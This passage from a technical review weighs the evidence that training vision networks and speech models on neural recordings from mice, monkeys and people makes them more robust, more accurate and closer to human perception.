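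VGG-19 was used again, this time as the network being trained. It learned to classify the photographs in Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 categories, and to predict the monkeys' responses to them. The test applied 14 distortions at five levels of severity, in four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation.

Safarani and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on each distortion by that of a labels-only network, then averaged the 14 ratios. The average was 118% for the monkey-trained network and 98% for one trained on shuffled responses. These figures are relative, so if the labels-only network recognised 20% of the blurred photographs, an 18% improvement would bring it to 23.6%. The monkey-trained network did better on 9 of the 14 distortions but showed no overall benefit on the weather group. Safarani and colleagues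 point out that an earlier network with a hand-built model of V1 as its first stage was also weaker on weather. V1-like processing may do little to help networks recognise images distorted by effects such as fog.

The neural term shapes the network only up to one fairly low layer, so even a perfect teacher has limited influence. Safarani and colleagues measured that limit with the robust artificial teacher mentioned earlier, which they call an oracle. The comparison took four steps:

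1. They trained a network on clean pictures mixed with pictures that had the 14 test distortions. An extra penalty discouraged the chosen layer from responding differently to two distorted versions of the same photograph.
2. They froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean pictures.
3. They fitted a readout that turned the layer's activity into simulated V1 responses to clean pictures.
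4. They trained a new network on these simulated responses and the labels, exactly as they had done with the monkey data.

The new network was trained without distorted pictures, yet it did nearly as well as the oracle on most distortions. Responses to clean pictures can therefore transfer robustness from one network to another. Safarani and colleagues report that the monkey-trained network often came close to the oracle too. The oracle had an unusual advantage because it was trained on the same distortions that appeared in the test. Their main argument for learning from a brain instead is that nobody can list in advance every way a camera image might degrade.

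They also repeated the experiment with real responses in place of predicted ones, and the score fell from 118% to 109%. The drop resembles the mouse result on denoising, but some of it could come from the smaller number of pictures. The real responses covered only the 24,000 photographs that the monkeys had seen, while the predicted ones covered all 100,000 in the classifier's training set. The mouse experiment is better evidence about denoising because both of its teachers relied on photographs that the mice had seen.

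A further check varied the ratio of neural to labelled examples across 12 settings. Networks that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after allowing for differences in clean accuracy. With shuffled responses, this relationship was about 200 times weaker.

This more robust network was about three points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images. Kapitonova and Ball cite the experiment as one in which cortical recordings improved image recognition, but recognition improved only for distorted images. The ordinary network would be the better choice for someone whose photographs are mostly clean.

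### Accuracy on clean pictures

In *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties*, Federer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to match the similarities between macaque V1 responses to different images, with the earlier aim of improving ordinary accuracy. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* that the best of Federer's networks reached 49.5% on CIFAR-100. Their own labels-only network reached 47.4% with the same training settings, so the gain was probably about two points. Federer's network was also less affected by wrong training labels.

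Pirlot and colleagues thought the similarity loss limited the method. An electrode array records about 100 neurons at a time, and these neurons respond to only part of the picture, but the loss forces an entire layer of the network to resemble them. Federer's version also gave noisy and reliable neurons equal weight, which the mouse experiment had avoided by weighting each cell.

A deep version of canonical correlation analysis was used to compare the network's activity with the brain's. It first passes each through its own small network, so it can also find nonlinear relationships. The recordings came from three anaesthetised macaques in ten sessions. The monkeys were shown 956 pictures 20 times each, including 270 natural photographs and many striped gratings. The trained network was CORnet-Z, which has four main layers named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the neural term applied to the V1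 layer.

Clean accuracy rose by almost five points, while Safarani and colleagues had seen it fall.

| Experiment | Network and pictures | Labels only | Correct recordings | Shuffled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safarani and colleagues | VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| Pirlot and colleagues | CORnet-Z, CIFAR-100 | 47.4% | 52.3% | within 0.4 points of 52.3% |
| Pirlot and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 68.6% | not reported |

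The last column makes the gain in CORnet-Z less impressive. When the recordings were assigned to the wrong pictures, the gain shrank by at most 0.4 points. Random numbers unrelated to any brain worked about as well, though the real recordings did slightly better than every substitute. Federer and colleagues had found much the same, and concluded that the overall statistics of the recordings mattered more than the responses to particular images.

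So most of the five points came from generic regularisation. This may also explain why the two groups disagree about clean accuracy. Safarani and colleagues already limited overfitting in several other ways, including randomly cropping, flipping and rotating the pictures, so one more constraint had little overfitting left to reduce. CORnet-Z was trained with fewer of these methods. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 40 passes through the data when it was trained on labels alone, but kept rising with the extra term.

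The correct pairing mattered more in two other tests. CIFAR-100 groups its categories into 20 families, such as small mammals, and Pirlot and colleagues measured how often the network chose a category from the right family. This rose from 59% to 64.5%, mostly because the network was more accurate overall. But the share of wrong answers that were in the right family also rose, from about 22% to 26%. This share was higher with the real recordings than with shuffled or random data.

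The other test was an adversarial attack. Networks trained on correctly paired recordings resisted moderate attacks better than networks trained on shuffled ones. Under strong attacks, no network could recognise the pictures and the advantage disappeared. Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the brain's detailed responses protect against attacks, while its general statistics account for the accuracy. The evidence for this split is weaker than it could be, because they used a fast attack that calculates its change in a single step. The searches that Zhe Li and colleagues ran are much harder to withstand.

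The monkeys were also unconscious, and some of the photographs showed European landmarks that were presumably unfamiliar to them. Pirlot and colleagues suggest that recordings from an awake animal, or from a person familiar with the objects, might provide a better training signal.

### Moving up the ventral stream

V1 deals mainly with edges and other local detail, so it seems poorly suited to training networks to recognise objects. Both the mouse and the macaque research groups expected higher visual areas to help more. In *Aligning model and macaque inferior temporal cortex representations*, Dapello and colleagues (2023) tested inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the far end of the visual stream. According to Kapitonova and Ball, training networks to resemble macaque IT made them agree more with human behaviour and resist adversarial attacks better. Closer agreement with human behaviour does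 not necessarily mean greater accuracy, because a network can also agree with people by making the same mistakes.

Showing that higher visual areas provide a better training signal than lower ones requires recordings from several areas under the same conditions, not just from IT. Shao and colleagues took their recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of 7-tesla fMRI data. They mainly used data from one person, who had seen 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. For each of seven visual areas, they fitted an encoding model and used it to train a separate copy of ResNet18 to classify photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. They applied the neural term near the output, so it could influence almost the whole network.

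All seven brain-guided networks withstood adversarial attacks better than the controls. Recordings from V1 and V2 helped least, and about equally. V4 helped more, and three higher areas that respond to objects, shapes and scenes helped more still. TO, an area towards the side of the brain, helped most. The order was broadly the same with five types of attack, with CIFAR-100 images (where the gains were smaller), and when the researchers reused the networks to write captions. Recordings from three other people also gave a similar order, which strengthens the evidence for a ranking that would otherwise rest on one trained network per area.

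The controls in the mouse experiment also show that the design of the encoding model was not responsible for the gains. In one control, the teacher was an encoding model with random weights that had not been trained on brain data, and it did not help. Two others used a properly fitted encoding model but paired its responses with the wrong photographs, which did not help either.

There are three reasons to be careful with the ranking.

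**The score doesn't show clean accuracy.** Shao and colleagues divide each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose an attack cuts network A from 80% to 40% and network B from 60% to 36%. B gets the better score, 0.6 against 0.5, although A classifies more pictures correctly both before and after the attack. A loss of clean accuracy is plausible, because Safarani and colleagues had found one.

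TO, the area that gave the best results, also had the highest noise ceiling and the encoding model with the most accurate predictions. Its success with still photographs is surprising because TO is known mainly for its sensitivity to motion. Shao and colleagues mention its role in perceiving three-dimensional shape as a possible explanation, but accept that data quality could be the reason instead. Adding noise to the TO recordings until they were no better than those from V1 would help to decide between the two explanations.

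Responses in higher areas may partly duplicate the information in the labels, because they differ more between categories. The shuffled controls used photographs chosen at random from all categories, so they removed this category information along with everything else. A late layer of a well-trained artificial network also separates categories and would have been the natural comparison for TO, as VGG-19 was for mouse V1, but the 2024 experiments did not use one as a teacher.

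Some of the other results are harder to explain by category information. The researchers made composite pictures with the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli. Ordinary networks mostly answered "broccoli", while people judge by shape. Guidance from higher areas shifted the answers towards "llama". Weight decay, a standard method that keeps a network's weights small, had a weaker effect. The brain-guided networks also resisted attacks designed for an ordinary network better than those with weight decay did, even when the two were equally smooth, meaning that small changes to a picture altered their outputs to a similar degree.

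A 2025 revision of the paper, now titled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, gives more attention to how cleanly the brain's responses separate categories, and proposes using this structure to make AI systems more robust. In the group's 2026 conference poster, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases*, Shao, Ren and colleagues report that brain-guided networks come to favour coarse detail as people do, though this does not explain the networks' robustness.

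### EEG and larger networks

An fMRI response takes seconds to build up, but a person recognises an object in a fraction of a second. *Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment* (Lu, Wang and Golomb, 2026) uses EEG, which is fast enough to follow recognition. Its network, ReAlnet, learns to predict people's EEG responses to pictures. Kapitonova and Ball report that this training made ReAlnet match both human brain activity and behaviour more closely.

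The improved match to human behaviour is more interesting than the improved match to brain recordings, because it follows less directly from the training. A network trained to predict brain responses should match recordings of the same kind more closely, so a better match to them mainly shows that the training worked. A network can also behave more like people without being more accurate or robust, so someone who wants a better classifier would still need to test its accuracy and robustness.

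It is also unclear how the benefit depends on network size. Most of these experiments used networks with 18 or 19 layers, and several used images no more than 64 pixels across. When Pirlot and colleagues used ResNet-50, which is deeper and more accurate than CORnet-Z, the benefit shrank from five points to half a point. They got the best result by switching off the neural term after the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Giving the neural term a quarter of the total loss or more made the network less accurate than one trained only on labels.

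Pirlot and colleagues had suspected beforehand that ResNet-50 already forms fairly brain-like representations from labels alone, so the recordings would add less. They may be right, but ResNet-50 was also trained on flipped and rotated pictures, so the smaller gain could equally be due to better protection against overfitting. Training both networks with and without these altered pictures would separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a five-point gain on a small network is a poor guide to how much a stronger network would gain from the same recordings.

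*Human-like cognitive generalization for large models via mental representation-guided supervision* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies brain data to larger models. The method aligns the structure of a model's image representations with the structure of people's fMRI responses, and Kapitonova and Ball report that it improves generalisation across visual categories. Such generalisation is harder to achieve than resistance to speckle, and closer to what people hope to get from brain data. People's own judgements of which pictures are alike are a serious alternative to fMRI data for this purpose.

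## Why brain-trained vision networks resist noise

Vision networks trained with neural recordings matched to the right pictures were usually more robust than those trained with shuffled recordings, so the brain's responses to particular pictures must have contributed something. The recordings could simply be training the networks to ignore fine detail, in which case blurring the input would have the same effect.

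### Coarse and fine detail

Any greyscale picture is a sum of striped waves. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it goes from light to dark and back across the picture. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, such as a dark dog against pale grass, and high frequencies carry fur, blades of grass and sharp edges. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, but random pixel noise is about equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides fine detail first. If noise changes each pixel independently by about 20 grey levels, averaging each block of four pixels cuts the noise to about 10 levels and leaves the dog's flank as dark as before.

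Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, tested whether the mouse-trained and monkey-trained networks relied on coarse detail. They made hybrid images that combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, such as a blurry cat overlaid with the fine outlines of a truck. When the cutoff frequency between the two is very low, nearly everything in the hybrid comes from the truck picture, and the network classifies the image as a truck. As the cutoff rises, the classification eventually switches to cat. The reversal frequency is the cutoff at which both classifications are equally likely, and a lower value means that the network relies more on coarse detail.

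They also looked for the smallest adversarial change that would fool each network and measured its frequencies. Such a change is concentrated in the frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

| Measure | ResNet18, labels only | ResNet18 with mouse data | VGG-19, labels only | VGG-19 with monkey data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal frequency (1 = finest detail the pixels can show) | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |
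| Frequency below which half the attack's power lies (fraction of the sampling frequency) | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Average smallest successful attack (grey levels out of 255) | 1.34 | 3.09 | 1.93 | 2.64 |

Both brain-trained networks shifted towards coarse detail. The mouse-trained one shifted much further, probably because neurons in monkey V1 prefer finer patterns than those in mouse V1. At the image sizes used in the experiments, the preferred frequencies are about 16.3 cycles per image for monkeys and 2.7 for mice. The mouse-trained network also gained more resistance to attacks, although the two experiments differed in network, images and loss as well as species.

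The low-frequency explanation also fits the pattern of results. The largest gains were on pixel noise, which damages fine detail most. Fog, snow and changes in contrast mainly affect low frequencies, and the monkey-trained network showed no overall benefit on weather effects.

### How much does blurring account for?

Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary ResNet18 to give it the same preference for coarse detail without neural data, then trained it on colour CIFAR-10 pictures. The network became about as robust as several that other researchers had designed for robustness. Varying the amount of blur produced a curve relating reversal frequency to accuracy on distorted pictures, and most of the robust networks lay close to it, except those trained specifically for such distortions. Too much blur reduced accuracy. The fit was looser on the larger ImageNet pictures, so the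 preference for coarse detail probably explains less of the robustness there.

Li and colleagues conclude that brain-trained networks are robust mainly because they prefer low frequencies, which carry coarse detail, but they don't estimate how much of the gain in robustness this explains. Their results show that mouse recordings produce this preference and that such a preference can produce robustness. However, they left the mouse-trained network out of the comparison with blurring because that network used greyscale pictures, so the results don't show whether a blurred network would match it. For the monkey data, they suspect that other features matter too.

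Safarani and colleagues had already found signs of this in the monkey-trained network. They took a noisy picture, recorded the activity it produced in the layer trained on monkey data, and searched for another picture that would reproduce this activity with a limited amount of total contrast. The limit forces the search to spend contrast where the layer is most sensitive. Approximately, each component of the picture keeps a fraction

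$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \gamma}$$

of its original strength, where *λ* is the layer's sensitivity to that component and *γ* depends on how tight the limit is. With *γ* = 1, a component with a sensitivity of 9 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with a sensitivity of 0.1 keeps 9%.

Reconstructions from the ordinary network contained much of the noise, while those from the monkey-trained network had cleaner backgrounds and stronger object boundaries. To test whether frequency alone could explain this, Safarani and colleagues filtered the original noisy picture so that it had the same strength at each frequency as the reconstruction. The filtered picture still had a noisier background and weaker edges than the reconstruction, so the network was doing more than blurring.

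On 70 undistorted photographs, the monkey-trained network also put more of its contrast into the regions where a separate program predicted people would look. V1 may help to direct attention in this way, but Safarani and colleagues stress that the finding is only a correlation. Their oracle network, which they trained directly on distorted pictures, was robust without emphasizing those regions.

### Changing the frequency preference directly

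Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the explanation more directly on the networks guided by human fMRI. Among these networks and their controls, the more robust ones relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.87). The correlation was higher still (0.98) for a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles. Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, had found that people need this band to recognise objects, and called it the human channel. Ordinary blurring leaves part of this band intact, so the earlier benefits of blurring could have come from it.

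Shao and colleagues then trained new networks without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they randomly shifted the stripes at all frequencies outside a chosen band. Each altered picture kept its contrast at every frequency, but only the chosen band still showed the object. This changed which frequencies the networks relied on.

Pushing networks towards the human channel made them less resistant to attack, and a stronger push made them worse. Pushing them towards low frequencies helped slightly or not at all, even though the resulting preference was far stronger than in the brain-guided networks. Pushing them towards both bands at once reduced their resistance. None of these changes brought the networks' representations nearly as close to the brain's as fMRI guidance did. The frequency preference therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided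 networks robust.

This is good evidence against the low-frequency explanation of the fMRI-guided networks' resistance to adversarial attacks. It is much weaker evidence about the mouse-trained network's resistance to pixel noise, which Shao and colleagues did not test. They also accept that altering training pictures may poorly imitate how the brain's wiring limits the frequencies its neurons respond to.

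They favor a geometric explanation. Brain-guided networks form tighter clusters of pictures from the same category, with clearer gaps between clusters, so an attack presumably has to move a picture further to change the network's answer. In their earlier work, the coarse arrangement of the clusters was enough to reproduce the benefit, at least qualitatively.

### Building in V1, or adding noise

Another option is to build what neuroscientists know about V1 into the network. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) did this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, after noticing that networks with a more V1-like layer were more resistant to attacks. The first stage of their VOneNets is a fixed bank of filters, each tuned to stripes of a particular width and orientation. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End* (2024) describes how the designers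 drew the widths and orientations at random from published measurements of V1 neurons and added random variation like that of real spikes. The rest of the network learns from labels alone.

VOneNets appeared more resistant to attacks and ordinary distortions, but the results for attacks are now in doubt. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, could not run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on any of the seven VOneNets they tried. They suspect gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack. The attack then fails even though small changes could still fool the network, so the test overstates the network's robustness.

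The evidence on ordinary distortions is stronger. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) removed the random variation and compared two versions of the filter bank. One copied the mix of filter settings found in primate V1, and the other spread the settings evenly over the same range. The realistic version was 7.85% more accurate on distorted pictures than a standard ResNet18, in relative terms, but slightly less accurate on clean ones. The evenly spread version was 8.72% less accurate on distorted pictures than the realistic one, enough to cancel the gain over ResNet18. The gain therefore depends on matching V1's mix of settings, not just on using V1-like filters.

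Some of the realistic version's advantage could come from a preference for coarser detail. Barbulescu and colleagues reject the idea that this version simply blurs the picture, because both versions have similar numbers of high-frequency filters. But in their own analysis, the filters with the most influence on later layers were tuned to somewhat lower frequencies in the realistic version.

The random variation might itself be useful. When the same picture is shown repeatedly, neurons' responses tend to vary together in particular patterns. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, imitated this in a small network that sorts 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. They measured how a distortion or attack changed the activity in one layer, then retrained the later layers on clean pictures while adding random noise with the same pattern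 of variation. The later layers learn to ignore changes that follow this pattern.

The pattern made a large difference. Under a moderately strong attack, accuracy was 54% with patterned noise and 26% with the same amount of unpatterned noise. On pictures with severe motion blur, it was 64% with patterned noise, 29% with unpatterned noise and 30% with no noise. However, patterned noise derived from one natural distortion gave little protection against most others, so an engineer would have to know which distortion to expect. Protection transferred better between attacks, but some of that protection may be gradient masking, since the pattern helped much less against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

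Preble and colleagues used no recordings, so their result shows only that patterned variability could be useful to a brain. It can't explain the gains from mouse data, which were largest with denoised responses.

### Are brains more robust than networks?

People who argue for training networks on brain data assume that brains are more robust than the networks. Brains are clearly more robust to fog and speckle, but this is harder to check for adversarial attacks, because an attacker needs the network's gradient and nobody can calculate one for a living brain.

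Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, got around this by attacking a model of the brain. They fitted a network to recordings from 21 sites in a macaque's IT cortex, used it to calculate small changes to pictures that should alter each site's response most, and showed the altered pictures to the monkey. They used each day's recordings to improve the model for the next day's attack. Over the last five days, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

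To compare IT sites with artificial units, Guo and colleagues divided the largest change they could cause in each one's response by how much that response normally varied between pictures. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet50. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The true gap between these networks and the IT sites is probably wider, because the attack on the brain relied on an imperfect model and the attacks on the networks did not. A barely visible change to a picture of a dog could make an IT site respond as strongly as it did to the category that normally produced its strongest response.

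Such a picture may not fool the monkey, because each attack targeted one site and the animal presumably recognises objects from many neurons at once, most of which the attack may hardly affect. The result still weakens the case for using individual IT responses as a defence against attacks, since adversarial training already produces artificial units that are at least as stable.

### Robust networks are not necessarily brain-like

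If brain-like representations were the main source of robustness, more brain-like networks should generally be more robust. Hoak and colleagues checked this in 118 vision networks, using 106 existing tests of similarity to brains, similarity to human behaviour and performance on difficult images. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under stronger ones. Some individual tests explained much more of the variation, particularly those involving texture and shape, so averaging may hide the kinds of similarity that matter.

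Adversarial training brings networks' preferred spatial frequencies closer to those of neurons in macaque V1, as Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*. The resemblance doesn't seem to extend to decisions about objects. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) estimated how strongly a brain or network favoured one category over another for each picture, such as "car" over "boat", and correlated these preferences between pairs of brains and networks. The correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys, and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks were more like one another than ordinary networks were, but even less like the monkeys.

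In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared how robust networks and people categorize pictures. They generated 1,008 pictures that led two robust networks to give different answers, such as "lion" and "golden retriever", and asked 60 people to choose between those answers. The four networks used to make the pictures predicted people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

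The first of these figures is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the design guarantees an average of 50%. A person who chooses "lion" must agree with one network and disagree with the other. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A gap therefore remains, though it would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

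This is consistent with the experiments in which brain data made networks more robust, because a network can become robust in several ways, most of which don't involve resembling a brain. Greater robustness alone is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to see as an animal does.

### Separating neural information from cheaper substitutes

The gain in clean accuracy on small networks came mostly from generic regularisation. That doesn't explain the mouse-trained network's resistance to pixel noise, but much of what the real neural responses added there is probably a preference for coarse detail, which a blur filter provides with almost no effort. The best candidates for a benefit that blurring can't provide are the monkey-trained network's emphasis on object boundaries and the resistance to attacks gained by training on responses from higher areas of the human brain, although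 category information could still account for the latter.

An experiment to settle this would train copies of one network on the same pictures, with equal tuning, and give each copy a different addition:

- real recordings
- recordings shuffled within each category
- a blur filter adjusted to give the same reversal frequency as the real recordings
- an artificial teacher that separates the categories as cleanly as the recordings do

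The researchers would compare copies matched for accuracy on clean images, using distortions absent from their training and attacks that don't use gradients. Fog would be an especially useful test because a preference for coarse detail should help little against it. If the copy trained on real recordings were still the most robust, the advantage would have to come from something in the neural responses beyond category information and coarse detail.

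## Speech and language models tuned on brain responses

Brain responses are harder to match to the words of a story than to the photographs in the vision experiments, which were shown one at a time and each had its own response. A speaker says about five words in the two seconds that fMRI takes to capture one image of the brain, and the blood response to each word peaks several seconds later. Researchers must therefore work out which words go with which response before they can train a speech or language model on these recordings.

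### Lining up a story with a slow signal

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) introduced the term "brain-tuning" in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*. They gave a speech model 16 seconds of audio, saved the pattern of activity it produced, then moved the window forward by a tenth of a second and repeated this. This produced about 20 patterns per scanner image, and a smoothing filter condensed them into one. To allow for the delay in blood flow, they related each scanner image to the patterns from the ten seconds around and before it.

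Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, use a version that is easy to write down. With one image every two seconds, the predicted response at image *t* is

$$\hat{r}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} W_k\, f(s_{t-k})$$

where *f* is the speech model, *s* is the sound at an earlier image, and each *W* is a table of weights with one row per voxel. The four terms cover sound from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier. If a voxel responds most strongly about five seconds after a word, the second and third tables get the large weights. The same scheme works for text models, with each word's pattern placed at the moment the person heard or read the word.

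In an ordinary encoding model, researchers fit only the tables and keep *f* fixed. In brain-tuning, they also use the gradient of the prediction error to update *f*, the speech model. Afterwards they discard the tables and keep the updated model.

### Changing all the weights or a few

A speech model may have 90 million weights, while a participant who listens for six hours provides about 11,500 brain images. Training that many weights on so little data could easily overwrite what the model learned in earlier training. To prevent this, Moussa and colleagues froze the part of each model that first processes the sound, changed the other layers slowly, and stopped training when predictions for two held-out stories no longer improved.

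Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a stricter precaution. It freezes an existing weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, *B* has 768 rows and 4 columns, and *A* has 4 rows and 768 columns. Training then adjusts only the 6,144 numbers in *B* and *A*, about 1% as many as in *W*, and can change the matrix in only four independent directions.

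LoRA seems to work as well as full fine-tuning at the current scale of brain data. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, tuned Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles video, sound and text, on fMRI from four people watching the sitcom *Friends*, then predicted responses to other kinds of films. Their predictions' correlation with the recordings was 0.187 with the model frozen, 0.217 after tuning all 20 billion weights, and 0.222 with LoRA, which trained 61 million parameters including the readout.

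### From reading to listening

The first experiments used text. In *Interpreting and Improving Natural-Language Processing (in Machines)* (2019), Toneva and Wehbe used recordings of people's brain activity during reading to examine several language models, including BERT, a model of about 110 million parameters that Google had released the year before. A change to BERT's early layers that improved its predictions of the recordings also improved its scores on tests of grammar. They didn't train BERT on the recordings, but the result suggested that doing so was worth trying.

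The same year, in *Inducing Brain-Relevant Bias in Natural Language Processing Models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe fine-tuned BERT on fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. According to Kapitonova and Ball, BERT kept its performance on language tasks. This was reassuring because tuning could have damaged that performance, but the result gave engineers no reason to use a brain-tuned model.

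Moussa and colleagues thought speech models had more to gain from brain recordings. These models predict activity in the brain's language regions quite well, but earlier work had found that they do so mostly through simple properties of the sound. If these regions contain information about meaning that the models lack, recordings might supply it.

The researchers used public brain recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, 6.4 hours in total. For each person, they kept the 30,000 to 50,000 voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, most of them in language regions and the rest in auditory cortex. They tuned a separate copy of each model for each person, using 24 stories for training, two to decide when to stop training, and one for testing.

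The three models each had around 90 million parameters. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT had learned from about 960 hours of audio by filling in hidden stretches of sound. Whisper had learned from 680,000 hours of speech paired with text, and the researchers tuned only its encoder, the half that turns sound into internal representations.

### Less reliance on the sound

Brain-tuning made Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT about 30% better at predicting new recordings from language regions. Whisper showed no significant improvement there, and none of the three improved in primary auditory cortex.

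To find out what the predictions relied on, Moussa and colleagues removed simple sound features from the models' representations. The features were the strength of the sound at each pitch, pairs and triples of adjacent speech sounds, and the movements of the tongue and other speech organs. For each one, they fitted a linear prediction of the model's activity from the feature, subtracted it, and measured how well the remainder predicted the brain. The impact of the feature is the percentage lost:

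$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{B_o - B_r}{B_o}$$

where *B*ₒ is the original score and *B*ᵣ the score after removal. If the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the impact is 60%. In language regions the impact fell significantly after brain-tuning in all three models, including Whisper. The tuned models therefore predicted these regions more by way of something other than the sound features, presumably meaning, although the subtraction removes only what a linear prediction can capture.

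In comparisons of word pairs, an ordinary speech model represents "divine" as closer to "divide", which sounds similar, than to "god", which is related in meaning. This bias towards sound weakened in the late layers of the tuned Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but stayed the same or grew in those of the original models.

### Gains by task

These results would matter to an engineer only if the models also became more useful. Moussa and colleagues tested this mostly with probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on the activity in a model's layers while the model stays fixed. For speech recognition, they retrained the whole model.

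| Task | What the model has to identify | Change after brain-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence type | Which of three sets a read-aloud sentence comes from | One of the two largest gains |
| Phonemes | Which of 39 speech sounds a clip contains | One of the two largest gains |
| Sequence understanding | Which of 46 actions a spoken request calls for | Gain |
| Word identity | Which of 35 command words a clip contains | Gain |
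| Speech recognition | The full transcript (Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT only) | Gain |
| Emotion | Which of six emotions an actor expresses | Slight gain in one model, slight loss in two |

The controls show that the correct pairing between sound and brain response matters. Further training on the stories' audio alone barely improved Wav2vec2.0, so extra exposure to the audio doesn't explain the gains. Training on brain recordings matched to the wrong parts of the story made the models worse than before. In vision, such shuffled recordings had often helped a little by reducing overfitting. A speech model that has already had hundreds of hours of training probably has little overfitting left to reduce, and training it towards the wrong responses damages what it has learned.

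It is harder to show that the training signal has to come from a brain. When the researchers trained the models to copy a larger version of Whisper, with 800 million parameters, the results were usually worse than with fMRI. But they also trained Wav2vec2.0 to copy Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, and this did slightly better than fMRI on sentence type and phonemes, the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. Moussa and colleagues take this as evidence that brain-tuning adds information about meaning, because text models contain a lot of it. But it is also evidence that, for those two tasks, a freely available text model can replace fMRI data. Brain-tuning still had the broader effect, since copying text models helped only on these two tasks.

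The two tasks are also odd tests of meaning. The sentence sets differ in purpose, with one written to expose regional accents and another to cover many combinations of sounds. Identifying phonemes is almost by definition about sound. A model that can predict which words are likely could do better at both tasks without understanding much. Identifying the action requested in "Wake me up at eight o'clock" is closer to what most people mean by understanding, and the gain on that task was smaller.

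The scores, except those for speech recognition, are averages across a model's layers, whereas an engineer would normally use the best layer. An average can rise because poor layers improve, even if the best layer doesn't. This may explain the strange results for Whisper, which improved substantially on the tasks but became no better at predicting language regions. Before tuning, its probes often did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Whisper's encoder feeds a decoder that transcribes speech well, so the encoder presumably already held the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract. Brain-tuning may have made that information easier to extract without adding much to it.

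Moussa and colleagues also found that the gains shrank when they used less fMRI data and when they tuned larger models on the same amount of data. On a few participants, the tuned 90-million-parameter HuBERT performed nearly as well as an untuned version with 320 million parameters. That is useful on a small device, but someone who can run the larger model has less reason to collect brain data.

### More people, languages and sounds

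A model tuned on one person learns from only a few hours of data and also learns that person's quirks. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained one model on several participants jointly. A response that recurs in different people is less likely to be noise. Kapitonova and Ball report that joint training improved both brain prediction and performance on semantic tasks, and Vaidya and colleagues report that it reduced the amount of data needed from a new person.

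Ying and colleagues found similar transfer in a much larger model. They trained LoRA adapters on recordings from three people, then froze the adapters and fitted only a new readout for a fourth person. The adapters improved brain prediction for that person 97% as much as for people included in the training. They also worked on recordings from another laboratory with a different scanner. Most of what the adapters learn is therefore common to different brains.

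*Fine-tuning Speech Models on Brain Responses Strengthens Semantic Content* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to tune the speech model WavLM, producing BrainWavLM. The tuned model predicted fMRI responses better than the original, and Ying and colleagues note that LoRA matched tuning of the whole model. But Vaidya and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BrainWavLM, point out that training on phonemes or on representations of meaning also makes speech models more brain-like. These training targets are again easier to obtain than brain recordings, and they produce at least part of the same effect.

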